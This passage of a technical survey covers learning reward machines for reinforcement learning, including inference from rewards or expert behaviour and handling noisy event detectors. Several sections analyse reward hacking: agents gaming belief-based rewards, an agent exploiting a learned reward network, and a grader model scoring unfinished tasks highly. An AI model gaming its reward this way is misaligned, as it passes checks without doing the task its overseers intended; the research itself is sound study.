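The four-state machine has the lower total objective value because it rules out labels that cannot occur. The search does not use rewards. After the search, the program sets each of the machine's reward outputs to the average reward observed for that state and label.

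With unlimited data from a policy that keeps trying every action, any perfect machine within the size limit minimises the objective, but a machine that minimises the objective need not be perfect. Toro Icarte and his co-authors describe a room in which a hidden force usually pushes the agent down when it tries to go up, and a button switches the force off. The best plan is to press the button and then fetch the cookie. But the force changes only how likely each label is, not which labels are possible, so a state that records the button press would not lower the objective. The learned machine may also record information that is irrelevant to the task, because the objective favours anything that makes labels more predictable.

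### The search and the learning loop

The full method works as follows:

1. The agent acts at random for 200,000 steps and records what it observes.
2. The program deletes immediate repeats of the same label and searches for the machine with the lowest cost, allowing up to ten states.
3. The agent trains a policy that takes both the observation and the machine state as input.
4. If a label appears that is not in N(u, σ), the program adds the current trace to its data and searches again. If it finds a machine with a lower cost, the agent switches to that machine and starts its policy from scratch.

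Deleting consecutive repeats of a label shortened a million steps to between 26,000 and 49,000 labels. This deletion assumes that seeing the same label twice in a row gives no extra information. The program therefore does not allow a machine to enter and leave a state on the same label.

Toro Icarte and his co-authors compared four search methods on 120 problems, with a limit of ten minutes each. Two were exact solvers, which can in principle prove that a machine is the best possible. The other two were forms of local search, which starts from a random machine, tries every change to a single transition, makes the best change, and repeats. One restarted from a new random machine whenever it got stuck, while the other, tabu search, kept a list of recent machines to avoid. An exact solver did best on small data sets. Local search with restarts did best on large ones, and it found the best machine,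 or tied for it, on 85 of the 120 problems. The 2019 paper had used tabu search, so switching to restarts improved on its results.

The agent can train its policy with a deep Q-network or with QRM. QRM's way of reusing experience causes a problem here because the machine state now carries information about what the agent cannot see. For example, the agent cannot find a cookie in the green room when the machine state means "cookie in the blue room", so using that step to update the state would teach the agent something false. The modified version of QRM updates a state only with steps whose labels are in that state's set N(u, σ). This excludes impossible steps but does not correct for steps that are more likely in one state than in another.

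### Results in three hallway tasks

The experiments used the cookie task and two others with the same layout. In the symbol task, a symbol in the orange room, sometimes with an arrow, indicates which symbol the agent must visit in the other rooms. In the two-keys task, the agent must open two doors to reach coffee, can carry only one key at a time, and has to remember where the keys are. Every action fails 5% of the time.

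The baselines were a deep Q-network that saw the last ten observations and three methods (A3C, ACER and PPO) that used a recurrent network as memory. They did better than random behaviour but made little progress on any task. Agents with learned machines reached an optimal policy on the cookie task and came close on the symbol task. On the two-keys task, QRM found considerably better policies than a deep Q-network using the same kind of learned machine. QRM also learned faster, but it was less stable when the machine came from tabu search, probably because it relies more on the machine being correct.

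The comparison favored the baselines in some ways. They received the same labels, and the graphs compare the best of 30 runs of each recurrent method with the median of 30 runs with learned machines. However, all three tasks suit learned reward machines, because a few propositions, which the researchers chose in advance, capture everything worth remembering. The results show that a small discrete memory can be much easier to learn than a recurrent one when someone supplies the right propositions.

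### Inferring a machine from rewards

If the agent can see the full state, it needs memory only for the reward, so a sensible goal is to find the smallest machine that reproduces the rewards. In *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019), the agent guesses a machine, trains on it with QRM, and compares the rewards it receives with the machine's outputs. An episode in which they differ is a counterexample. The algorithm then finds the smallest machine that reproduces the rewards in all the counterexamples collected so far.

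In the office gridworld, the agent might start with a one-state machine that always outputs 0. The four-step coffee delivery earns 1, so it is a counterexample, but a one-state machine that outputs 1 at the office can still reproduce it. Later the agent walks straight to the office without coffee and receives 0. A one-state machine cannot output both 1 and 0 for {office}, so the program has to try two states.

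For each size k, the program writes "there is a consistent machine with k states" as a formula in propositional logic and gives it to a SAT solver, which looks for true and false values that satisfy it. This problem is NP-complete, and SAT solvers did not scale to large cases, so Xu and colleagues used a faster heuristic. They prove that the method almost surely converges to an optimal policy in the limit if the program can find a smallest machine and episodes are long enough.

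In one of their tasks, a car must drive across a residential area, stopping at each intersection for exactly one time unit on ordinary roads and not stopping at all on priority roads. The agent learned an optimal policy within 100,000 steps, while Q-learning and a hierarchical method still received almost no reward after two million. The Toronto method could not learn this rule from shortened traces, because deleting repeats removes the difference between stopping for one time unit and stopping for two.

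Furelos-Blanco and colleagues use only the outcome of each episode. In *Induction of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), ILASP, a program that learns logical rules from examples, searches for the smallest set of transitions that fits the traces. The resulting automaton must accept traces that reached the goal, reject traces that ended in failure, and neither accept nor reject unfinished ones. Their longer paper, *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), proves that the translation of automata into logical rules is exact, so ILASP's solutions correspond to the automata that fit the traces.

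Later methods can add other information to the search. *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning* (2024) requires the machine to be compatible with an automaton generated by a language model. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) allows for uncertain labels.

### Noisy rewards

Exact matching fails when rewards are noisy. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) describes a mining task in which the agent collects equipment, digs up gold or platinum, and sells it at a price that varies. Two episodes with identical labels can earn different rewards, which no ordinary reward machine can reproduce. Even if no two episodes conflict this way, the program may keep adding states to fit random price changes.

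A stochastic reward machine outputs a probability distribution instead of a number. To learn one, the program needs a known limit ε on the size of the noise. It accepts a machine if every observed reward r is within ε of the mean μ on the corresponding edge:

|r − μ| ≤ ε

If a new episode violates this condition, the program first tries to adjust the means and searches for a new structure only if that fails. It also re-estimates the means from all the recorded rewards that fit. Corazza and colleagues prove that the machine's expected rewards converge to the true ones, unless the noise on one edge can hide a different average reward on another. Expected rewards are enough to learn an optimal policy.

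In the mining task, this method learned an optimal policy faster than an alternative that replayed each surprising episode 20 times and averaged the rewards. In a farming task, where episodes rarely repeated, the averaging method got stuck collecting repeats. Xu and colleagues' method timed out on both tasks because it tried to fit the noise, but all three methods did equally well without the noise.

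### Learning from an expert's behaviour

Sometimes the learner can watch an expert but not see the rewards. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) starts from the fact that the expert's actions depend only on the environment state and the machine state. If the expert acts differently in the same environment state after two different histories, those histories must have led to different machine states. In the patrol task, for example, an expert might head for B after visiting A, but for C after visiting A and then B. A SAT solver finds the smallest machine in which the two histories in every such pair lead to different states, and a separate step finds rewards that would make the expert's behaviour optimal.

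The method requires the environment's transition probabilities and the expert's action probabilities after every label history up to some length. Shehab and colleagues prove that a length of |S| · m² is enough, where |S| is the number of environment states and m is the maximum number of machine states. For a patrol task with 16 cells and four machine states, this bound is 256, but histories of length 6 were enough in practice. The solver found six solutions, which differed only in the names of the machine states. A variant works from a finite set of demonstrations, and the researchers applied it to recordings of mice and a simulated robot arm.

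*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* removes the labels too, so the solver has to infer which cells share a label as well as the machine. This requires far more comparisons. For the patrol task, histories of length 9 produced 414 million pairs that had to lead to different machine states, and storing them took almost 25 gigabytes of memory. An active version starts from the 1,152 solutions that fit histories of length 6. It then compares how the expert acts after pairs of longer histories, choosing pairs for which roughly half of a sample of those solutions predict the same machine state and half predict different ones. If the expert acts differently after the two histories, the program can discard the solutions that predict the same state; otherwise it discards nothing. This version used about 0.15 gigabytes for the pairs and found the correct machine by length 13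 in 96.6% of trials. It still requires a small discrete environment and access to the expert's action probabilities.

### Symbolic reward machines

*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) also does without a labelling function, but its agent observes rewards instead of an expert. The conditions on the machine's edges are formulas about the environment state. Instead of the label "coffee", an edge might require 2 ≤ x < 3 and 5 ≤ y < 6, where x and y are the agent's coordinates. The user supplies a template for these conditions, such as a range for each variable, and a solver fills in the numbers while searching for the smallest machine that reproduces the counterexamples.

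Krug and Neider prove that the learned machine converges to one equivalent to the true machine if the template can express the true conditions and the agent keeps observing every possible sequence of states. Their agents learned optimal policies in a discrete version of the office world, and good but not optimal ones in continuous versions of the office and of Mountain Car, a standard driving problem. A deep Q-network given the last 100 states did poorly, even though that history should have covered every stage of the tasks.

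The approach requires no hand-built event detectors, but it works best when the state variables are meaningful on their own. For example, a range of coordinates can describe a room, but a range of brightness for each pixel in a camera image would describe a cup of coffee poorly.

### When several machines fit the same data

A learned machine is identifiable if the data rule out every alternative that differs in some important way. Two episodes in the office gridworld show how this can fail. In the successful delivery, the labels are {coffee}, { }, { }, {office}, and the agent receives a reward of 1 on the last step. In the failed attempt, they are { }, {office}, and the agent receives 0. The usual two-state coffee machine reproduces both sets of rewards. So does a two-state machine that ignores coffee, changes state on every empty label, and gives a reward of 1 at the office after an even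 number of empty labels.

More data of the same kind would not necessarily help. Every unblocked move changes one coordinate by 1, so the routes between two given cells that use only such moves all have an even number of steps or all have an odd number. From the same start, the strange machine therefore predicts the right rewards even for longer walks that visit the coffee station once and then the office, as long as the agent avoids walls and other marked cells. If the agent bumps into a wall on an unmarked cell, it stays in place but adds an empty label, and the next delivery can expose the error. Preferring the smallest machine does not help because both machines have two states.

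Each method leaves some differences undetermined, even with unlimited data:

| Method | What it observes | Machines it cannot tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | labels and rewards | those that give the same rewards on all label sequences possible in the environment |
| Corazza and colleagues | labels and noisy rewards | those that also differ in the spread of rewards but not in the average |
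| Shehab and colleagues | labels and an expert's action probabilities | those that lead to the same expert behaviour |
| *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* | states and an expert's action probabilities | those that lead to the same expert behaviour, whatever the labels are |
| Krug and Neider | states and rewards | those that give the same rewards on all trajectories with positive probability |

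Many of these differences are harmless. For example, Krug and Neider's method learned one machine that lacked the true machine's final state, but the episode always ended before that state could matter.

Other differences matter a great deal to a designer. In a block-stacking task from Shehab and colleagues, the robot should build configuration a and then b without passing through a forbidden configuration d. The robot earns 1 on every step after it succeeds, but if it passes through d, it earns 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. Its later actions can't change its reward in either case, so the expert acts at random after both success and failure. When allowed four machine states, the solver found more than 1,000 machines that fit the data. When allowed three, it found only one, apart from renaming its states, but that machine has fewer states than the true one because the data can be explained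 without separate states for success and failure.

### Reading a learned machine as a statement of intent

The Toronto method learns a machine whose states record whatever helps to predict labels, and its search never uses the rewards. The learned machine is therefore not an account of what the designer wanted, though its small diagram can be mistaken for one. In the cookie task, the machine's four states are about where the cookie is, and the designer's reward needs only one state.

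A machine inferred from rewards describes the reward as written, including its faults. Suppose a vase stands in the office doorway and the programmer forgot to exclude breakages from the delivery condition. The agent breaks the vase while delivering coffee, and the label {office, decoration} comes with a reward of 1. Every machine consistent with that episode must output 1 there. A machine that output 0, as the designer would have wanted, would fail the learning program's consistency check. The convergence theorems guarantee agreement with the reward as written, so with more data the learned machine reproduces the flaw more accurately.

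The diagram may still help a person find the flaw, since an edge that gives a reward for "office ∧ decoration" is easy to question, but only if the agent has experienced that combination. On the original map the office holds no decoration, so the data do not constrain that edge and the solver can give it any reward. A reader could then find a fault that the reward does not have, or trust a correct-looking edge that has no evidence behind it. Showing how many observed steps support each edge would make this inspection safer.

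The vocabulary also limits what a reader can learn from the diagram. If no proposition records whether the household is asleep, a reader can't tell from a cleaning robot's machine that vacuuming at night is allowed, or that the designer would object to it. Symbolic machines have the same limit if their state variables don't include whether the household is asleep.

If an expert was following a badly written reward, learning from that expert can copy the reward's faults. Shehab and colleagues assume that the expert is optimal for some reward machine, apart from a known amount of randomness. If the expert is a robot trained on the faulty coffee reward, their method will search for rewards that make breaking vases optimal. It will also treat a person's habit of taking a bad route as part of the goal.

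## What happens when event detectors are wrong

Most of the results so far assume that the labelling function is always correct. If a robot's detector mistakes an empty cup for a full one, the reward machine moves to "carrying coffee" and the robot sets off for the office with an empty cup. The error carries forward because the machine computes each new state from the previous one.

Nodari and Cerutti (2023), in *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much wrong labels hurt performance in the cookie and symbol tasks. They gave QRM agents correct hand-built machines and trained them with perfect labels until they always succeeded. They then corrupted labels with a chosen probability, removing one proposition from a label or replacing it with a random one.

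| Chance of corrupting each label | Success, cookie task | Success, symbol task |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 84% | 99% |
| 30% | 61% | 97% |
| 50% | 45% | 93% |

Most wrong labels did no harm. A successful cookie episode takes about 36 steps, so at 1% noise up to 30% of such episodes contain a wrong label, yet fewer than 2% of all episodes failed. The harm depends on when the error occurs. In the symbol task, every failed episode ended with the agent at the wrong symbol. If the agent's first reading of the instruction is wrong, the machine enters the branch for a different symbol, and the agent pursues that symbol even if every later label is correct. In the cookie task, agents failed by running out of time. None of these agents were trained with noise, so the experiment does not show how well they could have adapted to it.

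### A framework for unreliable labels

In their 2024 paper, Li and colleagues train agents to cope with unreliable detectors. Their Noisy Reward Machine Environment has four parts:

- an environment, which the agent may see only partly
- a reward machine
- the true labelling function, which determines the rewards but which the agent cannot consult
- an abstraction model, which takes the history of observations and actions and returns a guess about something relevant to the task.

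The abstraction model could be a sensor, a trained classifier or a large pretrained model. During training, the agent receives rewards computed from the true labels. Afterwards it acts without them. Assuming that these rewards are available is reasonable when training in a simulator, but less so for a robot that learns in somebody's home, where computing the reward requires knowing what really happened.

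Li and colleagues prove that this problem is equivalent to a POMDP whose hidden state is the pair ⟨s, u⟩ of environment state and machine state. The pair changes as it does in the product MDP, but the agent sees only an observation of s. The proof relies on the abstraction model's output being a function of the agent's history, which means that a policy that uses the output is also a policy over histories. Changing the abstraction model therefore does not change the best return the agent can achieve, although a good model makes the policy that achieves it easier to learn.

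Perfect labels can contain information that the agent's history lacks. Suppose an environment is in one of two hidden states, each rewarding a different action, and all observations look the same. An agent without labels can only guess, and is right half the time. If a true label reveals the hidden state, the agent can be right on every step after the first. So an agent trained with a simulator's perfect labels may learn to rely on information that no real sensor could supply.

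Robot planners often handle noisy perception by reasoning over a probability distribution of possible states, according to the survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026). Li and colleagues apply this idea to the machine state. One module estimates the probability of each machine state (the belief), and the policy takes these probabilities as input along with the history.

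### Three ways to track the machine state

The running example is a mining robot that confuses gold with iron pyrite (fool's gold). The robot must dig up gold and take it to a depot, which earns a reward of 1. Four cells of its grid yield gold and two yield pyrite. The robot knows its position and recognises the depot, but it has only an estimated probability of finding gold in each cell.

The first method, Naive, treats the abstraction model's best guess at the label as correct. One of the pyrite cells has an estimated 0.6 probability of containing gold. Since that is more than half, the tracked machine state changes to "has gold" as soon as the robot digs there, and the robot heads for the depot with worthless pyrite.

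Independent belief updating (IBU) keeps the uncertainty. If the abstraction model gives label σ the probability Pr(σ) on the current step, the new belief in machine state u is

bₜ(u) = Σ bₜ₋₁(u′) · Pr(σ)

where the sum runs over every combination of previous state u′ and label σ that leads to u. This looks like ordinary probability, but it treats every step as a fresh chance for the event to occur. Suppose the robot digs k times in a cell that it believes is 30% likely to hold gold. IBU multiplies the probability of still having no gold by 0.7 each time, so its belief in "has gold" is 1 − 0.7ᵏ:

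| Digs in the same cell | IBU's belief in "has gold" | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.30 |

The correct belief stays at 0.3 because the cell either yields gold every time or never does.

IBU also cannot correct an earlier belief when new evidence contradicts it. If the robot later learned for certain that its rock was pyrite, the belief in "has gold" should fall to 0. But no arrow in the machine leads from "has gold" back to "no gold", so the formula cannot lower that belief.

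Temporal dependency modelling (TDM) avoids both problems by predicting the machine state directly from the whole history. Li, Chen and Vaezipoor (2022), in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, had already proposed predicting the machine state instead of each symbol. The predictor can be a recurrent neural network trained on histories paired with the true machine state. For the mining robot, it is enough to update the belief only on the first dig in each cell. Ten digs in the 0.3 cell then leave the belief at 0.3, while one dig there and one in the 0.6 cell give a belief of 1 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.72.

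Li and colleagues call a method consistent if, with an ideal abstraction model, it gives the correct belief after every history. All three methods are consistent when the agent sees the full state, but only TDM is always consistent when the agent sees only part of it. Consistency assumes an ideal model, though, and a trained network may still predict badly. TDM also needs training data specific to one reward machine, and some transitions may be too rare to learn. Naive and IBU can reuse the same detectors for any machine with the same propositions.

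### What the agents did

The researchers tested the three methods in the mining problem and in three domains that required neural networks:

- In Traffic Light, the agent drives along a road to collect a package and returns home. It has only a forward-facing camera, so it cannot see the light when it reverses into the intersection. Running a red light brings a penalty, which arrives when the agent gets home.
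- In Kitchen, the agent starts in the foyer of a house and must leave with three chores done. Each chore is already done with probability ⅓, but the agent cannot tell until it enters the kitchen. Opening the kitchen door and doing each chore cost 0.05.
- In Colour Matching, a robot car receives the name of one of 18 colours and must touch only the pillar of that colour before entering a portal.

For each of these domains, Li and colleagues trained the abstraction models on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour, labelled with the true propositions and machine states. They ran each method eight times, comparing the resulting agents with an "oracle" agent that saw the true labels and a recurrent network that did not use the reward machine. TDM learned about as quickly as the oracle and ended with similar rewards in every domain, while the recurrent network made little progress in any.

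The method used more labelled data than the 2,000 episodes. In Traffic Light and Kitchen, the researchers kept training the abstraction models on new labelled data while the agent learned. They wanted to check that partial observability remains a problem even with almost unlimited data. This is a fair test of the theory, but it makes the results less informative about detectors trained on little labelled data.

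Naive and IBU failed in different places:

| Method | Gold mining | Traffic Light | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | digs in the nearby pyrite cell and goes to the depot | reverses through the intersection, even on red | enters and does the chores |
| IBU | digs repeatedly in the same cells | waits for green | wanders around outside the kitchen |
| TDM | digs in several different cells | waits for green | enters and does the chores |

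The light is red less than half the time, so when the car reverses through it without seeing it, Naive always records no violation. The tracked machine state then gives the policy no sign of a possible penalty. IBU records the probability that the car ran a red light, which was enough for its agent to learn to face the light and wait.

In Kitchen the advantage is reversed. Outside the kitchen, IBU treats every step as a new ⅓ chance that each chore is done, so after t steps the probability it assigns to each chore being done is 1 − (⅔)ᵗ. After ten steps that is 0.98 per chore and about 0.95 for all three together, while the real probability that all three were done at the start is 1/27, or about 0.04. Naive rounds each ⅓ down to "not done", which is often false but luckily sends the agent into the kitchen, where it can see which chores are done.

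An inaccurate belief about the machine state did not always lead to a poor policy. In Colour Matching, all three methods produced effective agents, although only TDM tracked the machine state accurately when the agent behaved randomly. The detectors were least certain when the car was near the edge of a pillar's range, and a trained agent could drive closer.

Li and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, as a Traffic Light detector without special training. They showed it pictures of the grid and asked for the colour of the agent's cell. Naive and IBU tracked the machine state nearly as well with GPT-4o as with a network trained on true labels, and much better than with a network with random weights. The test used 100 recorded episodes in a very simple visual world, and the researchers did not train an agent with GPT-4o's labels. A better model would not have solved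 the reversing problem either, because the light is out of view while the agent reverses.

### Mistaken beliefs and specification gaming

An agent that loiters in the foyer until its tracker reports a clean kitchen has failed to learn a good policy because its inputs were misleading, not because its objective was bad. Its behavior resembles specification gaming, but an agent that games its specification scores well on the reward as written, and this one scores badly. It was trained on true rewards, so it earns nothing for leaving the kitchen dirty, whatever the tracker reports. The same is true of the agents that deliver pyrite or run red lights, since delivering pyrite earns nothing and the reward includes a penalty for running a red light.

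In the mining problem, the learning algorithm estimates an action's value by averaging over machine states, weighted by the agent's belief in each state. Digging again in the same cell raises the belief that the agent has gold. This can raise the estimated value of walking to the depot without changing the true reward, which is the only thing that discourages the extra digging.

The same behaviour would be gaming if the reward came from the belief instead. Suppose a designer has no true labels and rewards the kitchen agent, when it leaves, according to IBU's belief that the chores are done. The agent could then get a reward of 0.95 by spending ten steps in the foyer, and it would avoid the small penalties for opening the door and cleaning. The reward machine would be correct, but the detector and the rule for combining its outputs, which in this case are part of the reward as written, would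 be misspecified.

Newer models still make errors of this kind. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind robotics model, gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above a towel and had not clearly placed it there. The model gave only 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed. An agent trained on such scores could learn to stop once it gets a high score, even if the task is unfinished.

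### Learning a machine from noisy labels

The agents in these experiments all had a correct reward machine. Learning one from noisy labels is harder, because a single false label can make a successful episode look like evidence against the right machine. Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, address this with a method called Prob-IRM. It builds on the earlier work that used ILASP to find automata:

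1. The program calculates how likely each reported event is to be real. Suppose a coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee. Only 2 of the 108 office cells have coffee, so false alarms are common relative to real coffee, and a positive reading is correct with probability of only about 0.65.
2. From each recorded episode, the program samples several possible label sequences, including each proposition with its calculated probability.
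3. ILASP searches for the machine with the lowest total cost. Longer machines cost more, and so does every sampled sequence that the machine classifies wrongly. Sequences that come up often carry a larger penalty, so it can be cheaper to ignore a rare false label than to add a transition for it.
4. The agent trains with an IBU belief over the machine's states. If the belief at the end of recent episodes disagrees too much with what happened, the program searches for a new machine.

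The last step requires the agent to know for certain when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded. Although Prob-IRM does not need true labels, it therefore still needs a reliable source of this information, such as a human supervisor.

In the office gridworld, agents with learned machines did about as well as agents with hand-built ones, except on the noisiest version of the coffee-and-mail task and the two noisiest versions of the patrol task. When every relevant sensor was noisy, the method worked reliably only if about 75% or more of detections were correct. At 50%, the program did not finish within 24 hours.

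Parac and colleagues extended the method in 2026 to neural networks and continuous environments. In their main tests, only the sensors for the first event or events in the task were noisy, with 80%, 90% or 100% of detections correct. Prob-IRM solved all three water-world tasks and two of the office tasks, coffee and coffee-and-mail, at every level. It solved the third office task, the patrol, at 90% and 100%, but one difficult set of runs lowered the result at 80%. The earlier ILASP method, which assumes perfect labels, solved the office tasks without noise but did much worse with it. A recurrent network without a reward machine never solved the office tasks consistently.

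Longer tasks remain a problem. With 80% of detections correct, performance was high for sequences of up to three locations, began to fall at four and dropped sharply at five. If a task needs five detections and each is right 80% of the time, all five are right in only about a third of episodes, so the program has few clean examples to learn from. In a more realistic test, the researchers used trained classifiers as sensors, some of them quite inaccurate. Agents with learned machines did only slightly worse than those with the hand-built machine, but neither reached optimal performance.

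At each training step, Prob-IRM's reward is the rise in the agent's belief that the task is complete, minus the rise in its belief that the task has failed. This could let the agent game the reward as in the kitchen example, because IBU beliefs can rise without new evidence. In an example from Parac and colleagues, the agent stays at a coffee station and receives the same reading three times, and its belief that it has coffee climbs from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96.

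They report that this had little practical effect in their experiments, but a related problem appeared in the coffee task when every relevant sensor was noisy. With the hand-built machine, small probabilities of false detections added up until the program ended some episodes too early. The learned machines performed better because they let the belief in success build up more slowly. So a machine that describes the task correctly is not always the best one to run on unreliable labels.

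### Using more information about the errors

*RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) improves the belief update. Its detector is a general-purpose vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. The update uses measured rates of missed events and false alarms for each proposition, and estimates of which labels are likely in each machine state. The machine also encodes physical constraints, such as that a drawer must be unlocked before it can open, so a false report of an open drawer cannot complete the task while the drawer is locked. Unlike IBU, this update can lower the belief in a stage if later images fit that stage poorly.

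They trained agents on stored data with each type of update and measured actual task success, averaged over five runs. The differences were largest with a simulated robot arm:

| Task | Naive | IBU | New update | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and window | 59% | 49% | 98% | 98% |
| Close and lock both | 16% | 13% | 53% | 97% |
| Put a cube in the drawer | 84% | 84% | 87% | 86% |
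| Put a cube in the drawer and open the window | 53% | 44% | 73% | 72% |

IBU scored no better than Naive on any of the four tasks. This supports Li and colleagues' warning that keeping a probability does not help much if the program updates it wrongly. In a simple gridworld where the model's labels were already accurate, all the methods did about equally well. When the researchers randomly flipped 2% of those labels, the new update kept success rates at 79% and 85% on two tasks, while Naive fell to 55% and 70%.

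The new update requires more preparation. Parac and Ardon estimated the detector's error rates from a small set of correctly labelled episodes, and experts wrote the machines and the label estimates for these experiments. By comparison, *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* learns its detectors from a fixed labelled dataset and, like Naive, tracks the machine state by treating each prediction as correct.

The new update still falls short on the locking task, the only task that required recognising a closed drawer and window, which the vision-language model did least reliably. The update assumes that errors in successive images are independent once the true label is known. If the model misreads the same closed drawer in image after image, the update counts each mistake as new evidence.

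## From plain language and labelled data to reward machines

For most of the agents described so far, people drew the reward machine or wrote the formula behind it, and programmed the event detectors by hand. Recent systems learn the detectors from labelled examples and use language models to write the machine. Both changes save a lot of work but can put mistakes into the reward.

### Learning detectors from labelled examples

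In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li and colleagues start with a fixed set of recorded episodes in which every step has its true label. They use these episodes to train a neural network to predict labels from environment states. The agent receives no other true labels and no true rewards. When a person supplies a reward machine over the same propositions, the agent runs it on the predicted labels to compute its own rewards, then trains on them with ordinary reinforcement learning. The same network works for any reward machine over those propositions, so a new task needs no new labelled data.

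The researchers tried this in two environments. GeoGrid is an 8 by 8 grid with six coloured circles and triangles, and its five propositions are the three colours and two shapes. Its data came from 5,000 episodes of 100 random moves each. DrawerWorld is a simulated robot arm with two drawers and three boxes. Its eleven propositions cover which drawers are open, which boxes the arm has lifted, and which box is in which drawer. The researchers steered the arm themselves for 350 episodes and never deliberately handled more than one box in an episode.

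A hand-written program produced the labels in both environments. The experiments therefore show what an agent can do with labels, but not that labels are easy to get. GeoGrid alone used about half a million labelled steps.

### Shaping from 2|AP| value functions

An agent exploring at random almost never opens a drawer and lifts a box, so it also needs intermediate rewards. Li and colleagues learn a potential that depends on both the environment state and the machine state, so that it rises as the agent gets closer to the next event.

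Learning a separate value function for every possible condition on an edge is out of the question. Five propositions allow 2³², or over four billion, conditions with different meanings. The researchers instead learn one value function for making each proposition true and one for making it false. With |AP| propositions, that is 2|AP| functions, or 10 in GeoGrid and 22 in DrawerWorld. They combine these with two rules:

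V(φ or ψ) ≈ max(V(φ), V(ψ))

V(φ and ψ) ≈ min(V(φ), V(ψ))

The rule for "and" can greatly overestimate the true value. Suppose a red circle and a green triangle are each 3 steps away, but the only red triangle is 11 steps away. With γ = 0.97, reaching red and reaching a triangle are each worth 0.97², or 0.94. The rule also gives 0.94 for "red and triangle", whose true value is 0.97¹⁰, or 0.74. For "red and blue", which no single object satisfies, the true value is 0, but the rule still gives a positive number. Parac and Ardon used the same rule in 2026 and found that it sometimes produced misleading rewards.

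The rule for "or" can instead give a value that is too low, but only when chance is involved. If a one-way door leads to a red cell or a blue cell with equal probability, "red or blue" is certain and has a value of 1. Red alone and blue alone each have a value of 0.5, so the rule gives 0.5.

The potential for a whole machine takes the best edge out of the current state u:

V(s, u) ≈ max over edges of [ V(condition) · (r + γ · v(u′)) ]

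Here r is the edge's reward, and v(u′) is a rough value for the next machine state, computed without considering the environment. Value iteration computes v with a much lower discount factor, because moving to the next machine state usually takes many steps. In GeoGrid the researchers used 0.97¹⁰, as if each transition took about ten steps. Applied to the coffee task, these settings give a potential of about 0.53 when the coffee is 11 steps away and 0.72 when it is one step away, so the agent is rewarded for approaching the coffee.

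In the experiments, however, Li and colleagues added V′ − V at each step instead of γV′ − V, because they found it worked significantly better. This loses the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged. With γ = 0.97, the change adds 3% of the new potential to the reward at each step, which gives the agent a small incentive to stay in states with high potential.

### What the agents learned

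The researchers trained five agents per method and scored them with the true labels, which the agents had no access to. Two of the baselines did not use a reward machine. One imitated the recorded episodes, given an LTL description of each. The other, an end-to-end reward model, was a recurrent network that learned to predict each task's rewards directly from the same data. It had the advantage of being given the test tasks in advance.

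| Task | Best return in the data | Ground-Compose-Reinforce | Same, without shaping | End-to-end reward model | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, green, then blue triangle | 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.04 |
| The same, as a loop | 3 | 5.36 | 4.68 | 0 | 0.03 |
| All six objects, by colour order | 1 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Three colours, avoiding triangles | 1 | 1.00 | 0.23 | −0.14 | −0.84 |
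| Hold up the red box | 736 | 1,538 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Find and lift the green box | 1 | 0.61 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a seventh task, the arm had to pick up all three boxes in order. No recorded episode contained a success, but agents trained with Ground-Compose-Reinforce learned the task, while every baseline scored 0. Shaping from the machine state alone did well on two of the grid tasks but scored 0 throughout DrawerWorld, so the distance-based potential was essential there.

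The end-to-end reward model failed differently in the two environments. In GeoGrid it predicted rewards near zero for most episodes, probably because it was trained on few successes. In DrawerWorld it predicted large rewards for the wrong behaviour, so the agent earned a high predicted return but almost no true reward.

This is specification gaming in which the specified reward is a neural network. The evidence is that the agent earned a high reward from the network while scoring 0 in the table. The zeros alone would not establish this, since an agent that never finds the boxes also scores 0. With Ground-Compose-Reinforce, by contrast, the true return improved in every task as the agent optimised its own rewards.

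Learned detectors might still be gamed. The end-to-end model had to learn the order of events from very few examples of success, and from none in the three-box task, while the competing method was given the order as a finished machine. A much larger dataset might have narrowed the gap. Separate detectors still have a practical advantage, because a developer can test the detector for "the red box is in the left drawer" on its own, using many examples where the statement is true and many where it is false.

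Li and colleagues hope that a formal language will reduce reward hacking, since it is unambiguous about how propositions combine. But they warn that the propositions can be ambiguous, and that if the detectors label states wrongly, the specification no longer matches what the person intended. An attacker might also craft inputs that make the agent treat an unfinished subgoal as complete.

### Labels from a vision-language model

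A vision-language model can replace the labelled episodes, as in the drawer and window experiments of Parac and Ardon. They asked Gemma 4, an open model from Google, about one proposition at a time. In GeoGrid it labelled 99.6% of cases correctly, and agents trained online with its labels ended up doing as well as agents trained with true ones. Its accuracy was much less even on images of the robot arm:

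| Proposition | Correct labels | Share of images where it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Cube is in the drawer | 99.3% | 17.0% |
| Drawer is unlocked | 98.3% | 51.8% |
| Window is unlocked | 97.0% | 54.5% |
| Drawer is open | 74.6% | 31.9% |
| Window is fully open | 59.0% | 36.1% |

A detector that always answered "no" would have been right 63.9% of the time on the last proposition. The failure on this proposition doesn't show in the 85.7% average over all five.

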